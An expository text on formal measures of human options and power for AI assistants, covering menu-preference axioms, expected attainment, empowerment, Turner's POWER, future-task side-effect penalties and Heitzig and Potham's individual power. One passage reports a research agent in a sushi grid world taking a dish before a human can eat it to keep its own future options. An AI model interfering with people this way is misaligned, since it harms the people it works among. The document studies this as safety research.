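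The condition that matters most here is independence. To mix two menus, take every pair of options, one from each, and form the lottery that gives the option from the first menu with probability λ and the other option with probability 1 − λ. Independence then requires that if menu *x* is better than menu *y*, mixing both with the same third menu *z* in the same proportions leaves *x* ahead:

if x ≻ y, then λx + (1 − λ)z ≻ λy + (1 − λ)z

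Dekel and colleagues defend the independence axiom in two steps. The first compares a coin toss between menus *x* and *z* with a toss between *y* and *z*. The two gambles differ only if the coin doesn't produce *z*, so the person should rank them the same way they rank *x* and *y*. The second step equates a toss between two menus with a mixed menu, from which the person chooses before the toss. If their later taste obeys the usual rules of expected utility, they make the same choice either way and face the same overall chances.

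Add that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, that it isn't indifferent between all menus, and that extra options never hurt, and the ranking must have the form

V(menu) = Σ over s of μ(s) · [max over rows r of U(r, s)]

Here U(r, s) is the expected utility of lottery *r* for taste *s*, and μ(s) is a nonnegative weight. If there are infinitely many tastes, an integral replaces the sum. If each taste is a wish for a single outcome *g*, U(r, g) is the probability that *r* assigns to *g*, and the formula is expected attainment.

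The proof describes a menu by recording, for each possible taste, the expected utility of the best lottery on the menu. Adding options that are only mixtures of others doesn't change this record. It doesn't change the menu's ranking either, because independence and continuity make such options worthless. When two menus are mixed, their records mix in the same proportions, since the best lottery for each taste is a mixture of the best ones from the two menus. Independence therefore allows the ranking to be represented by a linear score on these records. By a standard theorem of analysis, a linear score that never falls when a record rises must be a weighted total of the record's entries.

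Extra options sometimes hurt. Someone on a diet may prefer not to have a sweet snack in the cupboard. Dekel and colleagues allow for this by letting a set of options rank lower when it satisfies certain tastes better. Capacity and expected attainment can't represent this preference, because adding an action never lowers either.

These theorems support the form of the score much more than any particular use of it. They derive the weights from a complete ranking of menus, whereas an assistant has to find weights before it can rank menus. They also concern a person ranking menus for their own later use. An assistant could use them to learn from someone's past choices between menus, but if it has seen none, it can conclude from them only that a consistent ranking will correspond to some set of weights.

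### Probability and importance

The weight μ(s) isn't quite the probability that the person will have taste *s*, because the formula multiplies it by the utilities U(r, s). Doubling all the utilities for one taste and halving its weight leaves every menu's score unchanged. A goal can count for a lot because the person will probably have it, or because failure would be very bad if they did, and we can't tell which from a ranking of menus. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, criticises the earlier representations for this and uses outside information to solve the problem. If news changes the probabilities of the tastes but not how much each matters, we can identify the probabilities from how the person's ranking changes with the news.

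The difference between probability and importance matters little for scoring a menu, because the score depends only on their product. But an assistant needs information about both. Suppose the human wants outcome 3 with probability 0.1, so Menu A scores 0.9 and Menu B scores 0.8. If reaching outcome 3 when they want it is worth three times as much as reaching either of the others, Menu A still scores 0.9, but Menu B rises to 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.96. An assistant that had only counted how often people want outcome 3 would choose the wrong menu, because it would also need another source of information about how important that outcome is to them.

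### Valuing freedom by an expectation

In 1995 the economist Kenneth Arrow applied the idea to freedom of choice, valuing a set of options by how well it would serve each of the preferences a person might turn out to have. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* connects the same formula to both flexibility and "effective freedom of choice".

Averaging over a prior on goals handles the example of the train and the two cars without a separate rule about which options are similar. Suppose a traveller wants the train with probability 0.5, a car of any colour with probability 0.4, only a red car with probability 0.05, and only a blue car with probability 0.05. Adding a red car to a menu that has only a blue one raises the score from 0.45 to 0.5. Adding it to a menu that has only the train raises the score from 0.5 to 0.95. Colour has little effect on the score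 because the goals that depend on it have a total probability of only 0.1.

A drawback of averaging over a prior on goals is that freedom then has value only as a means. If the traveller is certain to want the train, a menu offering only the train is as good as any other. Someone who thinks people should have a choice even when their preference is known will object to this. The objection is weaker when the question is how an assistant can leave a person well placed, because the options are then meant to serve the person's goals.

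### Capacity and the independence condition

Ranking menus by capacity can break independence when actions are noisy. Menu C has three buttons, each of which reaches its own outcome with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. Its capacity is log₂ 3 − 0.569 ≈ 1.016 bits, slightly more than Menu A's 1 bit.

Suppose each panel is now connected through a loose plug that makes contact one time in ten. The rest of the time, the button has no effect and the machine picks one of the three outcomes with equal probability. This mixes each menu with the same lottery, with weight 0.1 on the menu and 0.9 on the lottery. Menu A's rows become (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). On Menu C, each button reaches its own outcome with probability 0.39 and each of the others with probability 0.305.

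| | Capacity, A | Capacity, C | Expected attainment, A | Expected attainment, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug always works | 1 | 1.016 | 0.667 | 0.9 |
| Plug works one time in ten | 0.01034 | 0.01016 | 0.367 | 0.39 |
| The same, with a light that shows contact | 0.1 | 0.1016 | 0.367 | 0.39 |

With the loose plug, Menu A has the higher capacity. The ranking by expected attainment under a given prior can't reverse like this, because mixing changes every menu's score to 0.1 times the old score plus the same constant, here 0.3.

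The reversal happens because capacity measures strong and weak influence differently. When the outcomes are nearly random whatever the person does, capacity is roughly proportional to the squared differences between an action's probabilities and the average over all the actions. Before the mixing, these squares add up to 0.5 for each button on Menu A and 0.482 for each button on Menu C. Menu C's third button gives it the higher capacity when the plug works more than about one time in five. Below that, Menu A has the higher capacity because its buttons' probabilities differ more from the average.

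Ranking noisy menus by capacity violates independence, which a weighted sum over goals always satisfies, so no prior on goals can reproduce that ranking, whatever importance each goal is given.

A defender of capacity can reply that independence is a condition on preferences between gambles, and a measure of control doesn't have to satisfy it. The variance of an investment's returns doesn't satisfy independence either, but it is still a good measure of how much they vary. Capacity measures how clearly the person's choice shows in the outcome, and two panels that are nearly equal on a clean line need not stay in the same order on a very noisy one. The capacity ranking does satisfy the weaker conditions that Dekel and colleagues require for their most general representation, because it is continuous and adding random mixtures of actions already on the menu doesn't change a menu's rank. Such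 a ranking still depends only on how well a menu could satisfy each possible taste, though it doesn't combine the results with fixed weights.

The reply works when capacity is only a measurement. It is less convincing when an assistant uses capacity to choose, because a ranking that determines choices is a preference. If the plug makes contact, capacity ranks panel C above panel A, and if it doesn't, both panels are useless. Yet an assistant that can't tell which will happen installs A, even though A scores higher in neither case.

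Capacity violates one step of the defence of independence, and the last row of the table shows which. If a light shows whether the plug made contact, the capacities are a tenth of the originals and keep their order. Without the light, someone watching the outcome can't tell a successful press from a lucky draw, and both capacities fall by another factor of about ten. Capacity therefore depends on whether chance intervenes visibly. That is reasonable to care about when sending a signal, but a person who wants outcome 3 gets it equally often with or without the light.

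### Average optimal value

Turner and colleagues extend the average of best results to agents that act over many steps. If V*(s) is the best discounted total of rewards available from state *s*, and γ is the discount rate, a number below 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward, their measure is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The factor in front keeps the score finite as γ approaches 1, even though the total of future rewards grows without limit. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end scores 1/2, and a state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there scores 2/3. If the agent has to come back each time it visits the other state, the score falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1, because the agent can collect that state's reward only every other step, and this matters more when later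 rewards get more weight.

Turner and colleagues argue that average optimal value handles time better than empowerment does. They give a small environment where a state's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is even or odd, so it never settles as the horizon grows. They also compare two states with equal empowerment at every horizon, only one of which lets the agent choose where to be midway independently of where to end up. That state has higher average optimal value because some reward functions depend on where the agent is at both times. They concede that one could repair empowerment by measuring the capacity from actions to whole trajectories, so their objection is mainly to empowerment measured only on the final state.

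They also try to reduce the dependence on the prior. Take any distribution over reward functions, and consider all the distributions one can get by swapping which states receive which rewards. If one state's options include a copy of another's, with the states relabelled, the first state has more POWER under at least half of the distributions that rank the two differently. This makes precise the sense in which more options are usually better. The result does not apply to Menus A and B, because neither contains a copy of the other.

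Anyone who defends averaging also has to accept that a minority of goals can determine the result, because an action can be better for most goals and still have a lower average value. In an example constructed by Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. Similarly, in the running example, Menu A is better for two of the three goals, but Menu B has the higher average under a uniform prior because its advantage for outcome 3 is much larger.

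### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, put a score of this kind to practical use. They wanted to stop an agent from doing unnecessary damage during a job, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room, without having to list every kind of damage. Their idea is that a side effect matters because somebody may later want to do something else in the same place. So they add a reward for still being able to do other tasks:

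extra reward = β · D · Σ F(i) · V*ᵢ(s)

Task *i* is to reach a particular state, and F(i) is the probability of that task. Krakovna and colleagues give every possible goal state the same probability. V*ᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps that the best route from s takes to reach the goal state. D is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. β sets how much future tasks matter, and it should be as high as possible without stopping the agent from finishing its current task.

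A reward for being able to return to the starting state is a special case of the future-task reward, with only one future task. In three small grid worlds, an agent with no extra reward caused one, one and two side effects per episode. The simpler reward protected a vase that the agent could walk around. It failed when the job required something irreversible, because the agent lost the reward whatever it did and so had no reason to avoid further damage. The future-task reward prevented the side effects in all three worlds when the agent computed it exactly. When a neural network approximated the values, the agent still caused an average of 0.12, 0.22 and 0.53 side effects per episode.

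The reward also gave the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In a grid world with a sushi conveyor belt, the agent took a dish off the belt before a human could eat it, because it could not use an eaten dish in any future task. *Be Considerate* (2021) makes clear that the reward depends on the agent's own ability to complete the tasks. An assistant that averaged over the human's goals would include eating the dish among them, so taking it would lower the assistant's reward.

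To remedy this, Krakovna and colleagues compared the agent with a copy that does nothing. The agent gets credit for a task only to the extent that the idle copy could also complete it. In a deterministic world, that credit is the lower of the agent's value and the copy's value for the task. This stopped the exact agent from touching the sushi, and the approximate agent interfered 0.05 times per episode, down from 0.64.

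They considered empowerment for the same purpose and couldn't see how to make it work. A designer could penalise a fall in empowerment relative to doing nothing, but if the agent broke a vase and saved the sushi, it would lose one possibility and gain another, so empowerment might not change. A uniform average over goals has the same weakness if the designer looks only at the total. But unlike empowerment, which is a channel capacity, the average has a separate term for each goal, so the designer can compare the terms one by one before adding them up.

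Comparing goals one by one also changes the purpose of the score. If the human would have Menu A by default and the same cap applies to the attainment probabilities, replacing A with Menu B scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0. That averages 0.533, compared with 0.667 for leaving A alone, because the assistant gets no credit for making outcome 3 reachable. The cap suits an agent that should do no damage while it works on something else, but an assistant meant to improve the human's position needs the uncapped average.

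## The case for counting attainable goals without a stated prior

Expected attainment requires a probability for every goal. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed individual power, a score that doesn't need these probabilities. Their robot calculates how well a person could attain each goal on a long list and adds up the results, so the score is roughly the number of goals within the person's reach. In August 2026 they revised the proposal and derived most of the formula from axioms. Pattanaik and Xu had defended counting options that always work, and individual power extends the count to goals that a person may try and fail to attain.

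### From one goal to a total

Each goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the kettle has boiled. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal on the list, a condition they call coverage, so the person has always attained something. For each goal *g* they define a capability C(s, g). It is 1 if the current state *s* already belongs to *g*, and 0 if the situation has ended without reaching *g*. Otherwise

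C(s, g) = γ × average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′

γ is again the discount rate, and the average assumes that the person acts as the robot's model predicts for someone who wants *g*. Suppose γ is 0.95 and someone wants to reach a garden two steps away, through a door that jams permanently one time in ten. Their capability is 1 in the garden, 0.95 just past the door, and 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.81, in front of the door.

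A capability is therefore the probability of attaining a goal, discounted for delay. On Menus A and B every outcome is one step away, so the discount lowers every capability by the same factor and can't change which menu is better. I leave it out of the figures below. Capabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no goal can outweigh the others by being worth far more.

Individual power combines the capabilities into one number:

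I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum is over all the goals on the list, and the designer chooses the number ζ (zeta). If the person is certain to be able to attain any of *k* goals and cannot attain the rest, the score is log₂ *k* for every positive ζ.

### What each axiom fixes

The revised paper derives this formula from seven axioms. One of them, neutrality, requires the score to depend only on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are, so it rules out uneven weights from the start. If people want outcome 3 only one time in ten, Menu A gives them what they want more often than Menu B, but the robot cannot use that fact under neutrality.

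The next axiom requires the score to be continuous and to rise whenever the capability for any goal rises. The second requirement rules out a score based only on the easiest goal or only on the hardest, because greater capability for any other goal wouldn't raise it. Continuity rules out a count of the goals that the person can attain with probability above one half, since that count jumps at the cut-off.

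Independence applies when two situations are equally good for some goal. How good they are for it must then make no difference to which situation ranks higher. This resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, with goals in place of uncertain events. Together with the previous two axioms, and a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1959, it forces the score into the form

I(s) = F(Σ f(C(s, g)))

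where *f* and *F* are continuous and increasing functions. The remaining axioms determine what *f* and *F* are.

Adding a goal that the person has no chance of attaining must leave the score unchanged, so f(0) must be 0. Adding such a goal can lower an average, however. If the list gains a fourth outcome that neither menu can produce, Menu A's expected attainment under a uniform prior drops from 0.667 to 0.5, while its total stays at 2. For a fixed list, totals and averages give the same ranking, because every total is divided by the same number.

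Reliability preference favours concentrating capability on fewer goals. Suppose someone can attain one goal with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. Reliability preference requires that changing these to 0.9 and 0.1 raises their power, even though the sum is the same. Welfare economists usually assume the opposite about income, where a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham keep that assumption when they compare people but reverse it when they compare one person's goals. This makes *f* strictly convex, so each further gain in a goal's probability adds more than the last.

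Delay invariance rules out all but one family of the remaining convex functions. It requires that the order of two situations stay the same when the robot discounts every capability by the same factor. The convex function f(x) = 2ˣ − 1 fails this test. It gives two certain goals a total of 2 and three goals with capability 0.7 a total of 1.87, so the two certain goals rank higher. Multiplying all the capabilities by 0.1 changes the totals to 0.144 and 0.149, so the three goals rank higher. Only powers of *x*, logarithms and negative powers avoid such reversals, and the last two are undefined for a goal with no chance of success. That leaves f(x) = x^ζ, up to a constant factor, and convexity requires ζ to be greater than 1.

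Composition additivity requires that if someone faces two panels that don't affect each other, and each of their goals is a wish for one result on each panel, their total power is the sum of their power on each. Their capabilities on the two panels multiply, so *F* has to be a logarithm. Two copies of Menu A then give 2 bits. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which of two menus scores higher, but it matters when the robot combines several people's scores.

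The case for ζ above 1 depends entirely on reliability preference. The other six axioms allow any positive ζ, including 1, which makes the sum an ordinary total of probabilities. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham simply chose ζ above 1 to give the robot a reason to reduce uncertainty. They compared someone who can choose between two certain outcomes with someone who can choose between two coin tosses. The second person has four goals, each with capability 1/2, so both totals are 2 at ζ = 1, and the certain outcomes have the higher total at any ζ above 1. The axiom states this preference in general terms, so it gives readers who don't already share the preference no further reason to adopt it.

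### Reliability against breadth

On Menu A the capabilities are 1, 1 and 0, so raising them to a power doesn't change them. On Menu B all three are 0.8, so the score is log₂ 3 − 0.322ζ bits.

| ζ | Menu A | Menu B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | log₂ 2.4 ≈ 1.263 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.102 |
| 2 | 1 | log₂ 1.92 ≈ 0.941 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.297 |

The order flips when 3 × 0.8^ζ = 2, which happens at ζ ≈ 1.82. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who allow ζ = 1, say that small values favour breadth, or many moderate capabilities, and large values favour peak capability. As ζ approaches 0, every goal with any chance of success counts in full, and as ζ grows without limit, only goals that are certain to be achieved count.

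Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, which puts Menu A ahead. Their main argument in the revised paper appeals to symmetry. Suppose there are *k* goals and every outcome satisfies exactly one of them. Someone who can bring about any of the goals scores log₂ *k* bits. If the same outcome occurs whatever the person does, the score is 0, and they read this as a case where neither the person nor "nature" has any power. If each goal comes about with probability 1/*k* whatever the person does, nature has all the power, and the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*. They want this last score to be as far below zero as the first is above it, which requires ζ = 2. With three outcomes, the scores are then 1.585, 0 and −1.585.

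The tidiness of this scale is a weak reason for deciding which panel somebody gets. A designer who accepted all seven axioms and chose ζ = 1.7 would install Menu B.

In practical terms, ζ = 2 squares each attainment probability, which gives the chance of succeeding in both of two separate attempts. If the person is equally likely to want any of the three outcomes and needs it on two occasions, they succeed both times with probability 0.667 on Menu A and 0.64 on Menu B. Reliability preference therefore suits someone whose plans depend on repeated success. It is harder to defend for a single press, where people get what they want four times in five on Menu B but only two times in three on Menu A.

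Heitzig and Potham note that the exponent works like the weighting of probabilities in the economist John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility theory, a "non-expected" utility theory. They don't discuss a drawback, which is that an unreliable plug can reverse the ranking of two menus. At ζ = 2, Menu A ranks above Menu B when the plug always works. With the loose plug that works one time in ten, Menu A has capabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, and Menu B has 0.38 for every goal. The totals are then 0.41 and 0.433, so Menu B ranks higher. Capacity produced the same kind of reversal with Menus A and C. The reversal can't happen at ζ = 1, because the total is then a plain sum of probabilities.

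Even so, ζ = 2 penalises misfires less than capacity does. If each of Menu B's buttons reaches its own outcome with probability *q*, Menu B scores higher than Menu A on individual power when *q* exceeds 0.667 at ζ = 1 and 0.816 at ζ = 2. Under capacity, *q* must exceed about 0.896, a threshold that individual power matches only at a ζ of about 3.7.

### Individual power and capacity

Heitzig and Potham reject capacity mainly because it has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals. They also object that it leaves out people's mistakes and beliefs, so a robot maximising capacity would offer as many options as possible and have no reason to ask for confirmation.

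In 2025 they also complained that the maximising distribution "has no real use", but a distribution used only for measurement doesn't need another use. They added that it is hard to find because the optimisation problem is non-convex. This is wrong for a one-step menu, where mutual information is a concave function of the input distribution. Any local maximum is therefore a global maximum, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm converges to it. They dropped the remark about non-convexity from the revised paper but still call the distribution harder to find.

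The two scores are nevertheless related. For a one-step choice, individual power is at least as large as capacity if

- each goal is a single outcome, and every outcome is a goal;
- ζ is 1;
- the human always picks the action most likely to attain their goal.

Coverage must also be dropped, because the starting state then belongs to no goal. The proof uses the number *d* from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which measures how much the frequencies of an action's outcomes differ from the overall frequencies.

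1. For any input distribution, the mutual information is the average of *d* over the actions.
2. Replacing the overall frequencies with any other distribution *q* can only raise this average. Choose q(s) = c(s)/Z, where c(s) is the attainment probability of outcome *s* and *Z* is the sum of all the attainment probabilities.
3. No action reaches *s* with a probability above c(s), so the ratio P(s | a)/q(s) is never more than *Z*. The average is therefore at most log₂ *Z*, which is individual power at ζ = 1.

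On Menu A both scores are 1 bit. On Menu B individual power is 1.263 bits and capacity is 0.663 bits, a gap of exactly 0.6. The gap comes from the misfires, the one press in five on Menu B that produces an outcome another button was eight times as likely to produce. Step 3 treats every outcome as if the human had pressed the best button for it, so it overstates the information from each misfire by log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or 0.6 bits per press on average.

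For larger ζ, individual power is still an upper bound, but on a different quantity:

max over p(a) of [I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) H(S′ | A)]

This measure subtracts an additional penalty for the noise in each action's outcome. At ζ = 2, it is 1 bit on Menu A and 0.663 − 0.922 ≈ −0.259 bits on Menu B, while individual power is 1 on Menu A and 0.941 on Menu B.

The inequality limits the gap between the scores in only one direction, and the scores can still rank menus differently. At ζ = 1, for example, Menu A has more capacity but Menu B has more individual power. The inequality also fails for people who make mistakes. If someone facing Menu A presses the wrong button two times in five, their individual power falls to log₂ 1.2, about 0.263 bits, while the capacity remains 1 bit.

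### Why the robot doesn't guess the goal

Heitzig and Potham contrast their approach with assistance games, in which a robot treats a person's utility function as unknown and learns it by interacting with them. Assistance games presuppose a fixed utility function that behaviour can reveal, but goals change, and someone who presses button 1 may want outcome 2 and have misremembered which button produces it. Listing possible goals requires only general knowledge of what people might want, so the robot needs no data about a particular person's goals. Heitzig and Potham expect this to reduce the risk from a mistaken model of those goals. The robot still needs a model of how someone with each goal would act.

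In a test in a small grid world, a locked door stood between a human and a green square. The robot didn't know that the human wanted to reach the square. It treated every open cell as a possible goal and learned by trial and error, with ζ set to 2. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The result shows that a robot can be useful without guessing the goal, at least when one obstacle blocks many goals at once. It is weaker evidence for this particular formula, because any score that rises with the number of cells the human can reach would reward opening the door.

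### Whether the score does without a prior

An equal-weight sum is the number of goals multiplied by an equal-weight average. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this to give individual power a Bayesian reading. Suppose there are *N* goals, all equally probable, and someone pursuing *g* achieves an abstract "success" with probability C(s, g)^ζ. Then

I(s) = log₂ N + log₂ (probability of success)

The last term is a log-evidence, the logarithm of the model's probability of an observed success. At ζ = 1, success means attaining the goal, so Menu A's score is 1.585 + log₂ 0.667 = 1 and Menu B's is 1.585 + log₂ 0.8 = 1.263. The values 0.667 and 0.8 are the expected attainments under a uniform prior.

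The same paper states that individual power "carries no prior". The robot knows the list of goals but "holds no belief over which member is live". For Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a prior belongs to an observer who tries to infer the goal from what happens, and the robot does not try to infer it.

The two statements are compatible because a prior can change with evidence. Suppose a robot watches someone repeatedly press button 1 on Menu B. A robot that started with a uniform prior would conclude that they want outcome 1 and switch them to Menu A, where button 1 never misfires. Heitzig and Potham's robot, with ζ = 1, would ignore the evidence and keep Menu B. (Heitzig and Potham mention a version with a changing prior as a possible middle ground.) Before there is any evidence, however, the two robots always choose the same menu. A designer who leaves the prior unstated still judges that outcome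 3 matters as much as outcome 1.

The robot also uses probabilities over goals when it plans. To foresee the results of its actions, it has to predict what people will do next, which depends on what they want. In the 2025 version it averages over goals drawn uniformly and independently, because Heitzig and Potham want it to allow for people changing their minds at any time. The revised version likewise averages other people's behaviour over their possible goals when it calculates one person's capability. A robot that predicts behaviour this way has beliefs about goals in the ordinary sense, even if it never revises them.

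The effect of equal weights also depends on how the designer divides the list into goals. Suppose outcome 3 is a room with two chairs, and anyone who gets there can sit in either. If the list has a separate goal for each chair, Menu B has four goals with capability 0.8, and its score at ζ = 2 rises from 0.941 to 1.356 bits. Menu A stays at 1 bit, so Menu B now ranks above it. Listing the chairs separately has the same effect as giving outcome 3 twice the weight of each other outcome.

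Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem, describing it as a distortion from dividing some goals into more variations than others. One remedy they consider is to make every state a goal, so that nobody has to write a list of goals. The designer then influences the score by choosing how to describe states. In 2025 they had warned that such goals cause problems when somebody refines the world model. Suppose outcome 3 is a lamp coming on, and a more detailed model also records whether it glows red or blue, which is decided at random. Button 3 now reaches each colour with probability 0.4. At ζ = 1 Menu B's score doesn't change, but at ζ = 2 it drops to log₂ 1.6, about 0.678 bits, although the panel works as before.

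## Whether the maximum protects against the worst goal

A designer who distrusts every prior on goals cannot rely on capacity as a score that holds up whatever the person wants. Menu A has the higher capacity, yet it never gives outcome 3 to someone who wants it. A theorem does equate capacity with a minimum of a maximum, which is the form worst-case guarantees take. But its worst case is over the person's actions, not their goals, and the guarantee is for someone trying to predict the outcome.

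### Capacity as a minimum of a maximum

Suppose an observer has to forecast the outcome without seeing which button the human pressed. The observer announces one distribution *q* over outcomes and loses log₂(1/q(s)) bits when outcome *s* occurs, so an outcome with a forecast probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. Someone who had seen the human press button *a* would have forecast that button's own distribution, P(s | a), or Pₐ for short. Compared with that person, the observer loses on average an extra

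D(Pₐ ‖ q) = Σ P(s | a) log₂ [P(s | a) / q(s)]

bits. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Pₐ from *q*. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if *q* rules out something the button can produce. The number *d* in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is this divergence, with the overall frequencies of the outcomes in place of *q*.

The redundancy–capacity theorem, which Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko proved in the 1970s, states that

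max over p(a) of I(A; S′) = min over q of [max over a of D(Pₐ ‖ q)]

The left-hand side is capacity. On the right-hand side, the observer chooses one forecast for the whole menu to make its worst performance on any button as good as possible. The proof for a finite menu is short.

1. Take any input distribution p(a), and let *m* be the overall frequencies of the outcomes under it. For any forecast *q*, the average divergence splits into two parts: Σ p(a) D(Pₐ ‖ q) = I(A; S′) + D(m ‖ q). To see this, multiply and divide by m(s) inside the logarithm.
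2. D(m ‖ q) is never negative, and the largest of several numbers is at least as large as their average. The worst button therefore costs the observer at least I(A; S′), whatever *q* and p(a) are. So the right-hand side of the theorem is at least the capacity, *C*.
3. It remains to find one forecast that costs no more than *C* against any button. Let p* be an input distribution that achieves capacity, and let q* be the outcome frequencies it produces.
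4. Suppose the human presses some button *a* with a small probability ε and otherwise follows p*. Call the new outcome frequencies r. The new mutual information is (1 − ε) times the average of D(P_b ‖ r) over buttons *b* under p*, plus ε times D(Pₐ ‖ r). By step 1 that average is at least *C*. The new mutual information can't exceed *C*, because *C* is the maximum, so D(Pₐ ‖ r) is at most *C*.
5. As ε shrinks to zero, r approaches q*, so D(Pₐ ‖ q*) is at most *C* as well. This holds for every button.

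*Universal coding, intrinsic volumes, and metric complexity* (2023) uses the first two steps to get its lower bound. The rest also follows from a general minimax theorem, as in *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017), because the average divergence is convex in *q* and concave in p(a). This route needs some care when divergences are infinite, so *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) mixes a little of the uniform distribution into every forecast and then lets the amount go to zero.

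### The radius of a menu

When the observer forecasts q*, the average divergence under p* is exactly *C*, and no button's divergence is larger than *C*. So every button with positive probability under p* has a divergence of exactly *C*, while buttons with zero probability may have a smaller one. This is why both actions of the lamp with the faulty switch have a divergence of 0.322 bits. By step 1, any forecast other than q* gives an average divergence under p* greater than *C*, so the best forecast is unique.

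With three outcomes, every distribution over outcomes is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for one outcome happening for certain. A menu is a few of these points, and the human can reach the points between them by mixing buttons. The menu's capacity is the radius of the smallest "ball" that contains the menu, and the forecast q* is the centre of that ball. The radius is measured by divergence, which usually changes when the two distributions swap places, so the ball isn't round in the ordinary sense.

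Ji and colleagues prove the same result for agents that act over many steps. They replace single actions with skills, which are whole ways of behaving that can respond to events. They show that empowerment is the radius of the set of distributions over future states that the agent can bring about, and use this to derive a lower bound on average reward under a symmetric prior. An agent with high empowerment is at the centre of what it can reach, which need not be the middle of the map. In one of their grid worlds, a key gives access to some closed-off areas, and the agent that maximises its empowerment collects the key before going to the middle of the room.

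On Menu A, the radius is 1 bit. Button 1 always produces outcome 1, so its divergence is log₂(1/q(1)), which is at most 1 bit only if q(1) is at least 1/2. The same holds for button 2 and outcome 2. Only the forecast (1/2, 1/2, 0) satisfies both conditions.

On Menu B the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and each button's divergence from it is 0.8 × log₂ 2.4 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.663 bits. Moving the forecast to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) lowers button 1's divergence to 0.483 bits but raises the other two buttons' to 0.774 bits, so the observer's worst-case divergence increases.

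In this picture, the goals are the corners of the triangle. Menu A is one full edge, and Menu B is a smaller triangle inside the large one. The radius depends on how far the buttons lie from their centre, but someone who wants outcome 3 needs a button close to corner 3. The divergence of a corner from the button that best serves it is log₂(1/c(g)), where c(g) is the attainment probability. This is 0.322 bits at every corner for Menu B, while for Menu A it is zero at two corners and infinite at the third. A worst case over the corners would therefore favour Menu B, but the worst case in the theorem is over the buttons.

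### Whose regret the theorem limits

The theorem comes from data compression. An engineer must design one code for messages from an unknown source. The code's redundancy is the number of extra bits it uses compared with a code designed for the true source. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) recounts Gallager's result that the smallest worst-case redundancy equals the capacity of a virtual channel whose input is the unknown source. It also describes a stronger version by Merhav and Feder, which implies that the code that minimises worst-case redundancy is also close to the best possible for most sources.

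*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) considers a learner that predicts data from an unknown parameter. It pairs this result with one for a fixed prior, under which the learner's expected error equals the mutual information between the parameter and the data. Capacity is the largest value of this mutual information in what the paper calls a "thought experiment" where one may change the input's distribution. On a panel of buttons, p* is therefore the observer's least favourable prior over which button the human pressed.

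An assistant that maximises the human's empowerment therefore picks the menu where the observer has the weakest guarantee. This is reasonable for a measure of influence, because when a person's choices make a large difference, anyone who doesn't know those choices will predict badly. But the formula includes only the observer's loss, not what the human loses by not getting what they want.

Individual power at ζ = 1 also has a worst-case form. Suppose the observer is judged on the worst single outcome as well as the worst button, so that an unlucky misfire counts in full. The best forecast then gives each outcome a probability proportional to its attainment probability, and the smallest worst-case regret is log₂ Σ c(s), by a result in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. This regret equals individual power at ζ = 1, and the forecast is the distribution *q* used to prove that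 capacity never exceeds it. The regret is 1 bit on Menu A and 1.263 bits on Menu B. The stricter standard for the observer therefore reverses the ranking of the menus, although nothing has changed for the person who presses the buttons. It is hard to see how either form could protect that person.

### An agent that adapts to an adversary's reward

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) brings the theorem closer to goals by putting an agent in the observer's place. It studies robots that practise without reward and learn a set of skills by maximising the mutual information between each skill and the states it leads to. The hope is that the skills will be useful when a task arrives.

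Each way of behaving has a distribution ρ over states, which records how much discounted time the agent spends in each. The agent settles on a starting distribution ρ. An adversary then picks a reward r(s) for every state, and the agent moves to a new distribution ρ*. Its loss is

min over ρ* of { [max over ρ⁺ of E_ρ⁺(r)] − E_ρ*(r) + D(ρ* ‖ ρ) }

where E_ρ(r) is the average reward under ρ, and both ρ* and ρ⁺ must be distributions the agent can actually bring about. The difference between the two averages is regret, the shortfall from the best behaviour available for that reward. The divergence is an information cost for moving away from the starting distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that it could represent the cost of learning the new task, or a precaution against overfitting to a few noisy samples of the reward.

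Their theorem is that the smallest worst-case loss equals the largest mutual information between skills and states. The best starting distribution is the average over the skills that achieve this maximum. A short argument shows why:

- Whatever the reward, the agent can move all the way to the best distribution for it, ρ⁺. It then has no regret and pays D(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). If it starts at the centre, this is never more than the radius.
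- The adversary can make it pay that much. It picks the feasible ρ⁺ that is furthest from ρ and sets the reward of each state to log [ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)]. Against this reward, the agent can do no better than to move all the way.

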